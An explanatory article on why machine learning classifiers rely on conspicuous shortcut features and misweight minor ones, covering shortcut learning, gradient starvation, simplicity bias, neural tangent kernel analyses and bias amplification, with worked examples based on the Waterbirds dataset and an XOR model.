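# Why machine learning systems amplify the strongest signals in their inputs and overweight minor features

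## What strong signals, minor features and shortcuts are

A machine learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. For example, a model trained on enough labelled photographs of animals can name the animal in a new photograph. These models do not weigh the information in an input by how much it matters. A model may rely almost entirely on the most conspicuous clue without using a better one that is harder to detect. It may also change its answer because of a detail that most people would ignore.

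Much of the research on this is called shortcut learning, a name that comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* by Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020). They brought together failures that researchers had previously treated separately, such as dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect (named after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was watching its questioner). They defined shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more demanding conditions.

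### How a classifier learns

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories. Suppose one is trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs, and 95% of the waterbirds in the training photographs are in front of water, while 95% of the landbirds are in front of land. The classifier can then get the right answer from the bird itself, and usually from the background too.

The classifier uses adjustable numbers called weights to compute a score for each photograph, then converts the score into a probability that the bird is a waterbird. Training uses a measure of how wrong that probability is, called the loss. According to the lecture note *Machine Learning* (2025), the usual loss for neural networks is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. The loss is 0.01 when that probability is 0.99, 0.69 when it is 0.5,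 and 4.6 when it is 0.01.

The gradient gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) describes a landscape in which each point is a choice of weights and the height is the loss. Training moves downhill in steps proportional to the steepness and to a setting called the learning rate. Most neural networks are trained by stochastic gradient descent, which calculates each step from a small batch of examples.

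A model with only two weights shows what a training step does. The bird feature is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and the background feature is +1 for water and −1 for land. Both weights start at zero, so the model gives every photograph a one-half probability of showing a waterbird. For each photograph, the slope for a weight is the predicted probability minus the correct answer (1 for waterbird, 0 for landbird), times the value of the feature. The average slope over the training photographs is −0.5 for the bird and −0.45 for the background. With a learning rate of 1, the first step sets the weights to 0.5 and 0.45. The background gets nine tenths of the weight of the bird, even though the bird alone determines every correct answer.

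The loss depends only on the predicted probabilities and the labels, so two models that output the same probabilities have the same loss even if one responds to beaks and the other to shorelines. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) points out that infinitely many functions fit any fixed training set perfectly, and that developers have only limited control over which one training finds. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) argues that minimising training error leads a model to learn every correlation in the data, including those that come from how someone happened to collect it.

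Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated a shortcut with a toy problem. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network could have used at least three rules, based on shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) or location, and it learned to use location. It did well on new pictures with the same layout, so an ordinary test showed nothing wrong. Its performance fell to random guessing once the researchers broke the link between location and category. A convolutional network, another common kind, could not have taken this shortcut because its design keeps it from using location in that way.

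### Features, shortcuts and reliance

A feature is any property of an input that a model can use to make predictions. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, define it very broadly as the result of applying some function to the input. In a picture of a bird, the shape of the beak and the average blueness of the image are both features.

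Two further terms, predictivity and availability, come from *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023). Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the right answer in the training data. In the example, it is 100% for the bird and 95% for the background. Availability is how easily a model can extract and use a feature, regardless of how predictive it is. The background is more available than the bird because it fills most of the photograph, and because a patch of blue takes less computation to recognise than a webbed foot.

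The bird is the core feature, meaning it defines the task and stays predictive when conditions change. The background is a shortcut, or spurious feature, which predicts the answer in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Shortcuts cause errors under distribution shift, when the data a model is used on differs from its training data.

The definition of a shortcut varies between papers. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, found three formal definitions. One counts a feature as a shortcut if it fails under distribution shift, another if its link with the label is not causal, and the third if small adversarial changes to the input can break it. They argue that all three describe features that are easy to learn and misleading. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*,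 use a stricter version of the first definition, in which a shortcut adds information about the answer beyond what the core feature supplies during training, but adds none in use. By that standard, the water behind a bird would not qualify if every photograph showed the bird perfectly, but it would if some of the birds were small or blurred, because the water would then add information.

A feature can be present and predictive without the model using it. Reliance is how much the output depends on a feature, and it can be measured directly by changing the feature and observing the output, for instance by pasting the same duck onto a forest background. An easier first check is to look for examples where the feature points to the wrong label. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, starts with this check. It takes texts that contain a cue but don't have the label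 usually associated with it, and tests whether the model predicts that label more often than it does when the cue is absent.

The table applies both ideas to the bird classifier. It uses invented counts for a test on 1,000 new photographs with the same mix of backgrounds as the training data.

| Group | Photographs | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 475 | 470 | 98.9% |
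| Waterbird on land | 25 | 10 | 40.0% |
| Landbird on land | 475 | 470 | 98.9% |
| Landbird on water | 25 | 15 | 60.0% |
| All | 1,000 | 965 | 96.5% |

Average accuracy looks excellent, but worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst, is 40%. According to the check from *UNMASK*, this is because the model calls a landbird a waterbird in 40% of cases against water and in about 1% against land.

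This example is modelled on Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), and the real figures are similar. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto other backgrounds, matching bird to habitat 95% of the time. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. A standard image network, trained to minimise average loss, reached 97.3% average accuracy on new images but 60.0% in the worst group. It classified every training image correctly in all four groups, so the loss was close to zero even for the rare combinations, and the weakness appeared only on new images. Researchers still use Waterbirds as a test, for example in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026).

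### Three meanings of "strong"

Researchers say that models favour strong signals, but "strong" can mean at least three things, and a feature can be strong in one sense and weak in another.

A strong signal can mean a highly predictive one. Webbed feet, for example, are close to proof of a waterbird, but they are tiny, and under water when the bird swims.

"Strong" can mean easy to detect, a property called availability. Hermann and colleagues raise a feature's availability by making it larger or repeating it, and lower it by putting the feature through more layers of nonlinear transformation. The two-weight classifier shows the effect of size. If the bird's input is ±0.2 instead of ±1 and the background's is unchanged, the bird still predicts the label perfectly. But after the first step its weight is 0.1, so it adds only 0.02 to the score of a waterbird, while a water background adds 0.45.

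In the remaining sense, a strong signal is one that is present in most examples. Suppose webbed feet are visible in one photograph in twenty and count as zero in the rest. Only the photographs that show them contribute to the slope, so the first step gives the feet a weight of just 0.025, even though they always indicate the correct label when they appear. Lampinen and colleagues found that prevalence has an effect of its own. They trained networks to report several unrelated features of the same input, and both simpler features and more prevalent ones tended to account for more of the network's internal activity, even when it reported all of them accurately. This is evidence about what networks represent internally, and does not by itself show how much a decision relies on each feature.

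These senses of strength are hard to separate in practice. Hermann and colleagues criticise an earlier mathematical definition of strength for mixing predictivity with availability. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), which analyses training using an approximation called the neural tangent kernel, reports that a shortcut's measured availability rose as the shortcut became more closely correlated with the label. A study that tries to vary only predictivity can therefore change availability too.

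### Overweighted compared with what?

A minor feature is one that deserves little weight. Saying that a model overweights it requires a standard for how much weight it deserves. Three standards are in use, and they can give very different answers for the same model.

The first is the weight that the Bayes-optimal classifier would give, meaning the classifier with the fewest possible errors on the training distribution. A classifier can meet this standard and still rely heavily on a shortcut. Suppose many of the photographs are blurred, so that the visible shape of the bird points to the right answer only 90% of the time, while the background does so 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. The optimal weights are the logarithms of the odds, about 2.2 for the bird (odds of 9 to 1) and 2.9 for the background (19 to 1), so the optimal classifier follows the background whenever the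 two conflict. It is then wrong about every waterbird on land and every landbird on water, which makes its worst-group accuracy zero even though nothing went wrong in training. Hermann and colleagues allow for this by subtracting the optimal classifier's reliance on a feature from the model's and counting only the difference as bias.

The second is the best weight under the conditions of use. If the blurred photographs in use show each kind of bird equally often on water and on land, the background carries no information and its proper weight is zero. The rule that was optimal in training now scores 50%, while a rule that used only the bird would score 90%. Arjovsky and colleagues give a numerical example in which X₁ helps to cause the target Y, X₂ is a consequence of Y, and both are useful for predicting Y. When the random variation in Y has a variance of 10, the weights with the smallest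 error are 0.09 on X₁ and 0.91 on X₂. But if anything changes the way X₂ arises, those weights can produce errors of any size, and only weights of 1 on X₁ and 0 on X₂ are safe.

This standard works only if researchers state the conditions, which Bell and Wang complain they rarely do. No model can perform well under every possible shift, and whether a correlation still holds may depend on whether the new photographs come from another city or another continent.

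The third standard is the weight that a knowledgeable person would give a feature. An ornithologist would look at the bill and the feet, treat the habitat as supporting evidence, and ignore the date stamp. This standard is the easiest to apply to a language model reading a question, where nobody can write down the training distribution or the optimal classifier for it, but it is also the least exact. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", and add that in medicine one may want a model to do better than people do. Bell and Wang observe that the designers of Waterbirds assumed the background to be irrelevant, which is a decision about what the task is.

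Their survey of 287 papers, which could each fall into several categories, gives an idea of how researchers choose among these standards. In 44% of the papers, a correlation is bad because it does not generalise, which is roughly the second standard. In 36% it is bad because the feature is irrelevant to the task, and in 18% because a human would not use it. Both reasons are closer to the third standard. Harm to people is a concern in 28%, and formal causal definitions appear in only 4%. The Bayes-optimal weight is not one of the categories. It is mostly useful for artificial data, where the researchers defined the distribution and can calculate the weight.

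### Ignored or overused

Studies of weak features seem to conflict. Some find that models ignore them. One proposed mechanism is gradient starvation, in which a dominant feature makes the training error so small that learning about everything else slows down. Other studies find that models give features of little value more weight than they are worth, or change a correct answer after someone adds an irrelevant sentence to the question. For the bird classifier, the first group of findings suggests that the model would never learn about webbed feet, and the second suggests that the date stamp could influence its predictions.

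One model can both amplify a strong signal and overweight a minor feature. Geirhos and colleagues describe image classifiers whose decisions depended only on a single pixel. That pixel is a minor detail to a person, but it was a strong signal for the classifiers because it was highly predictive in the training data and easy to detect.

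## Mathematical analysis: why training favours the strongest signal

The two-weight bird classifier uses logistic regression, one of the simplest methods in which a strong feature can reduce how much the model learns from a weak one.

### Two features of different size

Suppose two features both predict the label perfectly, but one has size 3 and the other size 1, so they differ only in availability. Their values are +3 and +1 for a waterbird, and −3 and −1 for a landbird. Training starts with both weights at zero.

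As before, each step changes a weight in proportion to the size of its feature and to the probability that the model still gives to the wrong answer. That probability, the gradient factor, is the same for both weights, so the weight of the larger feature grows three times as fast. A feature contributes its weight times its size to the score, so the larger feature contributes 3 × 3 = 9 times as much as the smaller one throughout training.

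The margin, or how strongly the score favours the correct answer, is the sum of the two contributions. When it reaches 4, the weights are 1.2 and 0.4, the contributions are 3.6 and 0.4, and the model gives the correct answer a probability of 98%. If the larger feature then reverses sign when the model is in use, the margin becomes −3.6 + 0.4 = −3.2 and the probability of the correct answer drops to 4%, even though the smaller feature still favours that answer.

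More training would help very slowly, because at a margin of 4 the gradient factor has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.018. If the small feature had reached the same weight of 0.4 alone, the factor would still be about 0.40, or 22 times as large.

Training on both features together reduces what the model learns about the small feature much more than what it learns about the large one. If the steps are small, the pair needs a training time (the number of steps times the learning rate) of about 5.8 to reach a margin of 4. The small feature contributes 0.4 to that margin, three quarters less than the 1.6 it would have reached alone in the same time. The large feature contributes 3.6, which is less than a tenth below the 3.9 it would have reached alone.

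### When the path of training matters

If the features always predict the label correctly, the training loss does not determine how to weight them. A model that used only the small feature, with a weight of 4, would have the same margin and loss as the model with weights of 1.2 and 0.4. No set of weights minimises the loss, because scaling up the weights always lowers it a little more. The path of training therefore determines which of the many adequate weightings the model ends up with.

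For linear models, Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that gradient descent on such data tends towards the maximum-margin classifier. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) builds on this result. The maximum-margin classifier achieves a given margin on every training example with the smallest weights, measured by the sum of their squares. A large feature needs less weight to reach the same margin, so for a margin of 4 the sum is 16 with the small feature alone, 1.8 with the large feature alone, and 1.6 with the 3-to-1 mixture.

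Noisy features lead to a different result. Suppose the larger feature is right 80% of the time and the smaller one 90%, with independent errors. Every weighting gets some examples wrong, and very large weights raise the loss because confident mistakes are penalised heavily. A linear model then has one best solution, and gradient descent converges to it from any starting point if the learning rate is not too high. At that solution, each feature's contribution is the logarithm of its odds of being right, which is 1.4 for the larger feature and 2.2 for the smaller. The features' sizes no longer affect the prediction, and the model follows the smaller, more reliable feature when the two conflict.

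Even here, stopping training early can change which feature contributes more. After the first step, the larger feature contributes almost seven times as much as the smaller one, which overtakes it only later.

Large networks are usually closer to the case without errors, because they can fit every training example, as the Waterbirds network did.

### What a second layer changes

In a two-layer network, a signal passes through one weight in each layer. Each training step changes each weight in proportion to the other weight. If both start near zero, they hardly change at first, then grow faster as they get larger. As a result, the network learns a slightly stronger signal much earlier than a slightly weaker one.

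In *Exact Solutions to the Nonlinear Dynamics of Learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2014) calculated how quickly linear networks learn. These networks have no nonlinear operation between the layers. Such a network learns each independent link between input and output separately if it is trained with squared error as the loss on uncorrelated inputs of equal variance. A link of strength s takes about (τ/s) × ln(s/ε) to learn, where τ depends on the learning rate and ε is the small value at which the link starts. The logarithm changes slowly, so the time is roughly proportional to 1/s.

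With ε at 0.01, a signal of strength 3 takes 1.9τ to learn and a signal of strength 1 takes 4.6τ. The learning of each signal follows an S-shaped curve, with a long flat start and then a rapid rise. When the network has half learned the strong signal, the weak one is at 6% of its final value. In a one-layer network under the same conditions, both would be half learned at the same time.

The network eventually learns the weak signal too, so this result is about the order of learning. That order affects the final model if training stops early, or if the hidden layer is too narrow to carry every signal, in which case the network keeps the strongest ones.

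With the logistic loss, the delay can become effectively permanent. If each feature in the 3-to-1 example has its own pair of weights, and each pair's product starts at 0.01, then the larger feature contributes 3.95 and the smaller one 0.05 when the margin reaches 4. That is a ratio of about 78 to 1 instead of 9 to 1, and the gradient factor has by then fallen to 0.018, as before. The higher ratio depends on the separate pairs of weights. If both features fed into a single hidden unit whose incoming weights started near zero, the ratio would return to about 9 to 1.

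Similar curves appear in a nonlinear network. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, studied a network trained with the cross-entropy loss. It had one hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. The time to reach a given confidence on a class is roughly inversely proportional to both the size of its inputs and how common the class is, so a class with inputs twice as large and three times as many examples gets there in about a sixth of the time. The exact formulas assume that each class consists of a single repeated example, which is far from true of real data such as photographs.

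In their formula for deeper networks, extra layers speed up learning but weaken the effect of input size. Tripling an input's size makes learning 3 times as fast with two layers of weights, but only about 1.7 times as fast with four.

### Gradient starvation

Tachet des Combes and colleagues coined the term "gradient starvation" for what happens to the small feature in these examples. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) defines the term more generally. The paper begins with a network with 500 hidden units that has to separate two classes of points in a plane.

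They trained the network on two almost identical arrangements of points. In one, no straight line could separate the classes, and the network learned a curved boundary that used both horizontal and vertical position. In the other, a slight shift opened a narrow gap between the classes, so a straight line could separate them. The network then used only horizontal position, and its boundary ran very close to the points. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard forms of regularisation (techniques for preventing overfitting) all failed to bring back the curve.

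The definition uses two quantities. The strength of feature i, written sᵢ, measures how prominent the feature is in the training data as the network initially processes them. The response zⱼ measures how much the trained model's output depends on feature j across the training examples. Feature i starves feature j if

dzⱼ*/d(sᵢ²) < 0,

where the asterisk marks the value at the end of training. In words, the stronger feature i is, the less the model ends up responding to feature j.

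"Feature" has a narrower meaning here than usual and refers to one of the independent patterns that singular value decomposition, a standard matrix method, extracts from the data. By this definition, the 3-to-1 example contains only one feature, because its two parts always vary together. Starvation in the formal sense requires features that appear in different mixtures in different examples.

The main theorem covers two features, each belonging mainly to its own group of examples. If neither feature appears in the other's group, the model has to learn both to fit all the examples, and learning one does not suppress the other. If the strong feature also appears faintly in the weak feature's group, learning it partly fits those examples too, which shrinks the gradient for learning the weak feature. Pezeshki and colleagues prove that a small overlap is enough to cause this, as long as the features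 differ in strength.

The proof assumes two classes, a very wide network whose weights barely change from their starting values, and a penalty on large weights so that training has a definite endpoint. It shows that the derivative is negative but not how large it is, so the effect can be tiny. Pezeshki and colleagues expect harm mainly when the strengths are very unequal. Morwani and colleagues object that the conditions for starvation are hard to interpret, which makes it difficult to predict which features in a real dataset will be starved.

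Starvation can also be useful. If the dominant feature remains reliable when the model is deployed, not learning the weaker ones protects the model from overfitting to chance patterns in the training set. Both papers on gradient starvation suggest that it may partly explain why neural networks generalise as well as they do.

### Shortcuts in a network's kernel

We can also predict what a network learns first from its neural tangent kernel. For any two inputs, the kernel measures how much a training step on one changes the output for the other. In a very wide network, the kernel stays almost constant during training, so learning splits into separate patterns called eigenfunctions. Each eigenfunction has an eigenvalue that determines how fast the network learns it.

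With squared error, the remaining error on a pattern with eigenvalue λ shrinks as e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate and t is the number of steps. In a linear model, two independently varying features of size 3 and 1 would have eigenvalues in the ratio 9 to 1. By the time the error on the larger feature has fallen to 1% of its initial value, the error on the smaller one is still 60% of its initial value.

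*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* applies this to clustered data such as Waterbirds, where waterbirds on water form a large cluster and waterbirds on land a small one. In a linear network, a pattern's eigenvalue is the average spread within the clusters plus a term that grows with the corresponding cluster's share of the data and with the square of the distance from the origin to that cluster's centre. If the centres are about equally far from the origin, the network first learns the patterns of the large clusters, which contain the shortcut.

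The same paper shows that big clusters can keep their advantage after training ends. Suppose the clusters' centres lie in perpendicular directions, each at distance 1 from the origin. The best linear solution under squared error gives a cluster's direction a weight of π/(v + π), where π is the cluster's share of the data and v is the average variance within clusters. The table compares a cluster with 90% of the data to one with 10%.

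| Variance within clusters | Weight for the 90% cluster | Weight for the 10% cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.09 |

The clusters' shares of the examples hardly matter when the clusters are tight, but when they are spread out, the large cluster gets about five times the weight of the small one. This is because weight on the rare direction helps only a tenth of the examples but adds noise to the output for all of them. The best solution itself has this imbalance, so longer training would not remove it.

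One explanation of shortcut learning attributes it mainly to cross-entropy, which keeps rewarding larger margins even after the model has classified every training example correctly. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* tests this by adding a penalty on large outputs. As the penalty grows, the relative weights of the features approach those of the squared-error solution, which still favours the big clusters. The reward for larger margins can therefore be only part of the cause.

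A limited check on ResNet-18, a standard image network, supported the theory. With the network trained on Waterbirds and on a dataset of celebrity faces, the labels based on the shortcut aligned more closely with the top eigenfunctions than the true labels did. However, the researchers picked the shortcut labels by hand after seeing the trained network's predictions, so the check did not test whether the kernel can be used to identify a shortcut in advance. In the theory, a more distant centre also raises a cluster's eigenvalue but can lower its final weight, so the order in which a network learns features does not always show how much it will rely on them.

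### A simple shortcut against a complex signal

The features discussed so far differed in size or in how common they were, but features can also differ in complexity. Simplicity bias is a model's tendency to use simple features even when complex ones are equally or more predictive.

Morwani and colleagues prove an extreme version for networks with one hidden layer. In their data, a single threshold on one feature separates the classes perfectly. The other features need a nonlinear rule, for example because one class has values in the middle and the other has values on both sides. At least one of these nonlinear features is also enough to classify the data perfectly. Within each class, all the features vary independently.

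Under these conditions, if training converges, the final network depends only on the threshold feature, no matter how many other features there are. Replacing all the other features of an input with those of a different input leaves the output unchanged. The proof requires an infinitely wide network in the rich regime, where the first-layer weights change substantially during training. For the lazy regime, where these weights barely change, Morwani and colleagues have a result only for a more specialised dataset.

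Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, drop the requirement that a straight boundary can separate the classes. They show that if a two-layer network starts with small weights, the hidden units that matter soon line up along a few directions. The data determine these directions, and widening the network doesn't add more.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses training from start to finish with a shortcut that is sometimes wrong, which none of these theorems includes. Each input is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same, a rule called exclusive or (XOR). Neither number predicts the label on its own, so a linear model would learn nothing from them. The third number is the shortcut, which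 equals the label in most examples, and the rest are noise.

The shortcut is right for the majority group of examples and wrong for the minority group, which makes up a fraction λ of the data (λ here is not an eigenvalue). A rule that used XOR would always be right, while one that used the shortcut would be right for a fraction 1 − λ of examples. The network has two layers of weights with ReLU units between them, and it is trained on fresh examples at every step. Training goes through three phases.

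1. In a very short opening phase, each hidden unit's weight on the shortcut takes the same sign as the unit's weight in the second layer. From then on, every unit pushes the output in the direction that the shortcut indicates.
2. The weights on the shortcut grow exponentially. The XOR weights can also grow exponentially, and nothing suppresses them yet, but the initial push they get from the data is smaller by a factor of about √d. At the end of this phase the shortcut alone determines nearly every prediction. Majority examples have a positive margin, and minority examples have a negative one of about the same size.
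3. In the final phase, which takes up most of training, the majority examples have such large margins that their gradients almost vanish. Growth of the shortcut weights slows, but it does not stop. Learning of XOR, which was merely slow before, is now exponentially suppressed.

As d grows, accuracy tends to 1 on the majority group and to 0 on the minority group. This happens within roughly the number of examples that would be enough for the same kind of network to learn XOR if the shortcut were absent. The network could represent the right rule, and the data contain enough information to find it, but the shortcut interferes with learning it.

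The theorem requires the minority share to be much smaller than 1/log d, so the share must shrink towards zero as the inputs get longer. In the worked example, the gradient factor is 0.018 for a majority example, which has a margin of 4, and 0.982 for a minority example, which has a margin of −4. One minority example therefore offsets about 55 majority examples, and the shortcut weights keep growing only if the minority share is below 1.8%. In the proof, the margin rises to around log log d, where the corresponding limit is about 1/log d.

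If the minority share stays constant instead, preliminary evidence suggests the opposite. In simulations with 100-number inputs and a large enough minority share, the shortcut weights grew, overshot and then shrank. Several hidden units learned XOR at around step 500, and with an even larger share the network eventually classified both groups perfectly. The network still retained the shortcut, with some units encoding XOR, others encoding the shortcut, and little overlap between them.

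LaBonte and Muthukumar have no full proof for this case, but they analyse a simplified version with a single hidden unit. Without XOR, the margin from the shortcut would settle at log((1 − λ)/λ), the weight the Bayes-optimal classifier would give a feature of that reliability. The XOR weight then grows slowly from its small starting value until it overtakes the shortcut. The table applies their formula to an XOR weight that starts at 0.01. Time is again the number of steps times the learning rate.

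| Minority share | Margin at which the shortcut settles | Time until XOR overtakes it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 13 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 59 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 404 |

Cutting the share of examples that contradict the shortcut from 10% to 0.1% makes the network take about 30 times longer to learn the core feature. A developer with a fixed training budget might therefore see a network ignore the core feature in one dataset and learn it in another, even though the datasets differ only in how often the shortcut fails.

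Results differ on whether longer training helps. Tsoy and Konstantinov find that simplicity bias intensifies late in training on XOR-like data. Their result relies on an assumption about small networks, which they checked by experiment. They suggest that features from the middle of training may transfer better to new conditions. In the simulations with a constant minority share, however, the core feature emerges late. Examples that contradict the shortcut may explain the difference, because they keep producing large gradients as long as the model relies on it.

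These results can help test the assumptions behind two remedies. Just Train Twice assumes that networks learn shortcuts first, and last-layer retraining assumes that the network represents the core feature even when its output relies on the shortcut.

### Rare features and minority groups

A rare feature, such as webbed feet that are seldom visible, has a small average gradient from the start. If the same examples also contain a common feature, the rare feature's gradient shrinks further as the model learns the common one.

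Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove a limit on what the model can learn in that situation. Every example of a class contains a common feature, and a fraction of them also contain a rare one. Neither feature appears in the other class, so both are fully informative. Training stops when the model reaches a chosen confidence on every example of the class. The score for the rare feature alone is then at most the score for the common feature alone multiplied by the fraction of examples that contain the rare one. The table shows the resulting upper limits on confidence when the model sees only the rare feature.

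| Confidence at which training stops | Rare feature in 50% of examples | In 10% | In 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 91% | 61% | 51% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 72% | 52% |

With only the rare feature, the network still classifies an example correctly, with 72% confidence, so Tachet des Combes and colleagues go too far in concluding from this result that it cannot. But the score behind that confidence is at most 0.9, against 9.2 for the common feature, so even a fairly weak signal in the other direction would reverse the decision.

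They also trained a network on photographs of cats and dogs, in which they had brightened all the dogs and darkened all the cats. The network was 100% accurate on new pictures altered in the same way and 43.2% accurate on unaltered ones. They attribute this to frequency, because brightness is present in every picture while whiskers, for example, are not. However, brightness is also a large and simple feature, so the experiment does not show which of these properties was responsible.

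The limit applies only if the common feature always accompanies the rare one. If the model can get some examples right only by using the rare feature, it keeps getting them wrong until it learns to use that feature, and their gradients stay large. In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Bolte and colleagues (2025) split the training loss into a majority part and a minority part to study how long a small group of such examples takes to influence the model.

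They compare two solutions, one that minimises the whole loss and one that minimises the majority part as if the minority did not exist. They call the latter stereotypical. If the minority part is small and smooth enough, the solutions come in pairs that lie close together. For linear regression, where each loss has a unique minimum, the distance between them is at most

2r × (1 + D),

where D is the distance between the solutions for the majority alone and the minority alone. The ratio r is small when the minority has few members, and also when its members vary little compared with the majority's. A small, uniform group therefore has the least influence on the solution.

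They also prove that every step that reduces the total loss also reduces the majority loss, except in small regions around the points where the majority loss is flat. So for most of training, minimizing the total loss moves the model in much the same direction as minimizing the majority loss alone.

Two solutions can have nearly the same weights and still treat the minority very differently. Bachoc and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on images with a 3% minority, first on the majority alone and then on all the images. Moving from the stereotypical solution, learned from the majority alone, to the one learned from all the images took 469 epochs (passes through the training data) on average, though the distance between them was only 0.6% of the overall size of the weights.

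Finally, the analysis gives a minimum for the extra training time. If a model passes through the stereotypical solution, reducing its remaining distance to the full solution to a fraction ε takes at least log(1/ε) divided by a number that depends on how variable the data are. This minimum barely depends on the size of the minority, so the proof shows that some extra training is necessary, but not that a smaller minority needs more.

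Their experiments support this. They removed images of one class from CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, and measured how much longer the network took to reach 90% accuracy on that class than to reach 90% overall. When 1% of the class remained, the extra time ranged from 145% for the largest network to 450% for the smallest. At 10% the range was 86% to 275%, and at 80% there was no delay. With 1% remaining, ResNet-18 got almost none of the rare class right for about 60 epochs. A model whose training stopped during that period would show bias amplification, because it would predict the rare class even less often than the class occurs in the data.

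The extra time also depends on factors other than the size of the group. It was 45% in a set of satellite images where 3% were bluish, but 416% in census data where 3% of the people were high-income women. All these figures are based on accuracy on the training data, which, as with Waterbirds, is a poor guide to accuracy on new examples from the minority.

### From small networks to large ones

These proofs show that ordinary training is enough to produce the bias. Gradient descent may settle on the larger, more common or simpler feature even when the labels are correct, the network can represent the right rule, and the data contain everything needed to learn it. A particular failure therefore need not result from mislabelled data or a faulty design.

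These proofs do not show how strong the effect is in a large network, and each depends on different simplifications. The kernel results hold for networks so wide that their weights hardly move, which leaves out the feature learning that makes deep networks useful. LaBonte and Muthukumar analyse feature learning, but in a two-layer network with one signal and one shortcut, whereas a photograph contains many of each. Theorems about what happens as d grows give no threshold for a particular dataset, although the simulations with 100-number inputs followed the predicted phases.

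The assumption of a single hidden layer is the hardest simplification to remove. Morwani and colleagues say that researchers understand which solution gradient descent reaches in a very wide network with one hidden layer, but have no comparably clear account for deeper networks. Morwani and colleagues argue that the simple case still matters in practice because developers often train a small network on top of a large pretrained model for a new task. The pretrained model may represent many features while the small network uses only a few of them.

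Gradient starvation sets in when a model already predicts its training examples with confidence. Language models often cannot predict the next word confidently, because several words may be plausible. For those predictions, the analysis of the noisy case, where a signal's reliability eventually matters more than its size, may apply better, at least if training lasts long enough.

The mathematics does provide predictions that people can test on larger networks. Enlarging a feature should increase a model's reliance on it even if its predictivity stays the same, and Hermann and colleagues carried out this kind of manipulation. Adding examples that contradict a shortcut should make the model learn the core feature sooner. LaBonte and Muthukumar warn against treating guarantees from simplified settings as evidence that a real system is robust, and call for empirical evaluation as well.

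## Mathematical analysis: how minor features get too much weight

Gradient starvation leaves weak signals with too little weight, but training can also give them too much. A model may have too few examples to estimate a weak feature's weight correctly. Many weak features may combine into a dominant signal. A neural network may also pick up irrelevant features while it learns relevant ones. Whether each of these counts as a mistake depends on which weighting is considered correct.

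### Too little data

*Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (Leino, Black and colleagues, 2018) examines how small training sets affect a classifier with two classes, 0 and 1. It defines bias amplification as the average of the prediction minus the label. If class 1 makes up 50% of the data and the model predicts it 60% of the time, the bias amplification is 10 percentage points.

Even the Bayes-optimal classifier can amplify bias. Suppose class 1 makes up 75% of the examples, and the only feature follows a bell curve in each class, with centres half a standard deviation apart. The feature carries so little information that the optimal classifier predicts class 1 about 99% of the time. If the classes are equally common, the optimal classifier has no such bias, and any bias in a trained model must come from training.

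Leino and colleagues generated data with two equally common classes. One strong feature has a higher average in class 0, and another has a higher average in class 1. The many weak features each average 0 in class 0 and 1 in class 1. The strong features' averages also differ by 1 between classes, but the weak features vary more from example to example. A feature's optimal weight is the difference between its averages divided by its variance. In one dataset, the variance is 1 for the strong features and 3 for each of 1,000 weak ones, so a weak feature should get a third of the weight of a strong one.

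Logistic regression with stochastic gradient descent gave the weak features more weight than the optimal classifier would. The excess grew with the features' variance and shrank with more training examples. On the dataset with 1,000 weak features, the model predicted class 1 about 74% of the time and was 74.9% accurate.

A single training step produces almost the same result. The first step depends on the class averages but not on the variances, so with a learning rate of 1 every feature gets a weight of magnitude 0.25. The constant that the model adds to every score stays at zero because the classes are equally common. A class 1 example scores about 250 on average, so the model nearly always classifies it correctly. A class 0 example scores about zero on average, give or take 14, so its classification is close to a coin toss. The model would therefore predict class 1 about 75% of the time.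 The optimal classifier would subtract a constant of about 167 and make almost no mistakes, so the missing constant causes most of the errors in this example.

The same arithmetic shows why the weak features must lean towards one class to cause the bias. If 500 leaned each way, the classes would average about −125 and +125 and the bias would disappear. In the experiments, the bias increased with the number of weak features leaning towards class 1, but it also required them to vary enough. With 256 weak features, the bias appeared only above a certain variance, which was higher when there was more training data.

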